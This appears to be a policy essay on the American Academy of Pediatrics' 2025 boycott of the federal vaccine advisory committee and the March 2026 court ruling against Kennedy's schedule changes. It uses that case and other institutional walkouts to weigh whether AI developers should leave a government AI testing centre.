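The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the committee a "rubber stamp" for industry, dismissed all 17 members and chose their replacements. Many of the replacements had expressed anti-vaccine views, according to *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics, one of about 30 outside organisations with a non-voting seat, said it would not attend the new committee's first meeting that month and would keep publishing its own recommendations.

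The government did not try to win the academy back. About five weeks later, it barred other medical organisations from the committee's working groups because it considered them special interests. These organisations had kept taking part but had gained little by staying. In December the health department cancelled about $12 million of the academy's grants, and in January 2026 a judge ordered the department to restore them.

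The academy's own schedule, published in August 2025, recommended Covid vaccines for all children aged 6 to 23 months, although the government had stopped recommending them for healthy children. In January 2026, without consulting even the committee he had appointed, Kennedy cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 16 to 10, by the count in Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026).

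### What the rival schedule added

The academy's schedule gave doctors an alternative when they no longer trusted the official one. California changed its law in September 2025 so that the state could rely on the academy and similar medical bodies, and by early 2026 more than 20 states had said they would not follow the CDC's shortened list. The main association of health insurers promised that vaccines the government had recommended before September 2025 would stay covered until the end of 2026.

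Americans also seemed to trust the doctors more than Kennedy. In a March 2026 poll, 77% said they trusted the academy, while only about 40% were confident that Kennedy was giving them trustworthy health information. The boycott may not have contributed to this gap, since the poll did not cover it and paediatricians were already popular.

But the academy could not replace the committee's legal role or make anyone pay for the vaccines it recommended. Your Local Epidemiologist explains in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* that several federal laws tie insurance coverage, the health programme Medicaid and free vaccines for poorer children to the committee's recommendations. Kennedy had also warned doctors that they might lose legal protection over vaccine injuries if their advice differed from the CDC's list.

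The academy and other medical groups therefore went to court. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, all the new committee's votes and the January schedule. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) lists what he blocked. He found that:

- The CDC had changed the schedule without the committee, although federal law required its involvement.
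- The new committee probably broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balance. Only about six members had meaningful expertise in vaccines.
- The government had given no adequate reason for abandoning its established process beyond a memorandum from the president.

The academy won this ruling while boycotting the committee, which suggests that a group can give up its place and still challenge a committee's balance if the committee's decisions harm it. Murphy accepted that the changes harmed the academy's members, who had to spend extra time explaining them to patients. An AI developer would need a similar injury, and might have one if an unbalanced committee's advice led to a rule that cost it money. The ruling is preliminary, though, and other courts have refused to enforce the balance requirement at all.

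The court blocked the new committee and the shorter schedule nine months after the boycott began. The government appealed in May, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026), and the suit appears to be unfinished. Trump has not changed his mind. He has since signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and urging parents to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

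The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also become a rival authority if its founders stopped working with the government's testing centre. It would face fewer legal obstacles than the academy did, because no federal law makes a benefit depend on the centre's findings. A hospital choosing an AI model could rely on a private auditor's report without losing any federal benefit. A rival would have more trouble in Europe, because companies that sign the EU's Code get lighter treatment from the officials who enforce the AI Act, and a private body cannot offer that.

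The planned body would also be less independent than the academy, and its evidence would be harder to check. Paediatricians do not make vaccines, and the trials they rely on are mostly public, so anyone who doubts the academy's advice can check much of the evidence. The three companies would be paying for a body that judges their own models, partly on evidence that only they hold. If they left the government's tests and asked the public to trust their auditors instead, they could not expect to start with the academy's 77%.

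### What the walkouts ended and what they won

| Walkout | Who left | The body two years later | What they had wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1991 | The main employers' confederation, with several thousand seats | Boards made up mostly of politicians; separate advisory committees | Got it: the unions lost their seats too |
| Poland, 2013 | All three union federations, together | A new council with more independence | Working-time law and pension age unchanged |
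| US facial recognition talks, 2015 | Nine groups, together | Had finished its code without them | No consent rule |
| US business councils, 2017 | 11 members, eight of them in one week | Both gone | Immigration and climate policies unchanged |
| US vaccine committee, 2025 | One medical academy | Most members suspended by a court (after nine months) | Old schedule back for now, through the court |

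Only the Swedish employers, who wanted to end the system of seats, achieved their aim mainly by leaving. Everyone else wanted officials to change a policy. Where policy did change, it was because of an election in Poland and a lawsuit over vaccines, not the walkouts.

This is awkward for an AI developer that wants to leave the American testing centre because the White House has too much control over it. The developer would be trying to restore the centre's independence, but leaving would more likely weaken or close the centre. Officials who have already moved senior staff to the White House might not mind. Trump mocked the first executives who left the business councils over Charlottesville, and ended both councils two days later. A developer that wants the centre to survive would do better to copy the Polish unions and bring a draft law that other companies also support, which it could do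 without leaving.

The Swedish case is more relevant to a developer that wants less oversight, because leaving a board could also remove its critics' seats. The Homeland Security board of 2024 put chief executives beside academics and civil rights leaders. If the developers had resigned from a board like that, a sympathetic government could have closed it on the grounds that it no longer represented all sides. The chief executives could still have reached the president directly, while the civil rights leaders would have lost one of their few regular meetings with the people who build AI.
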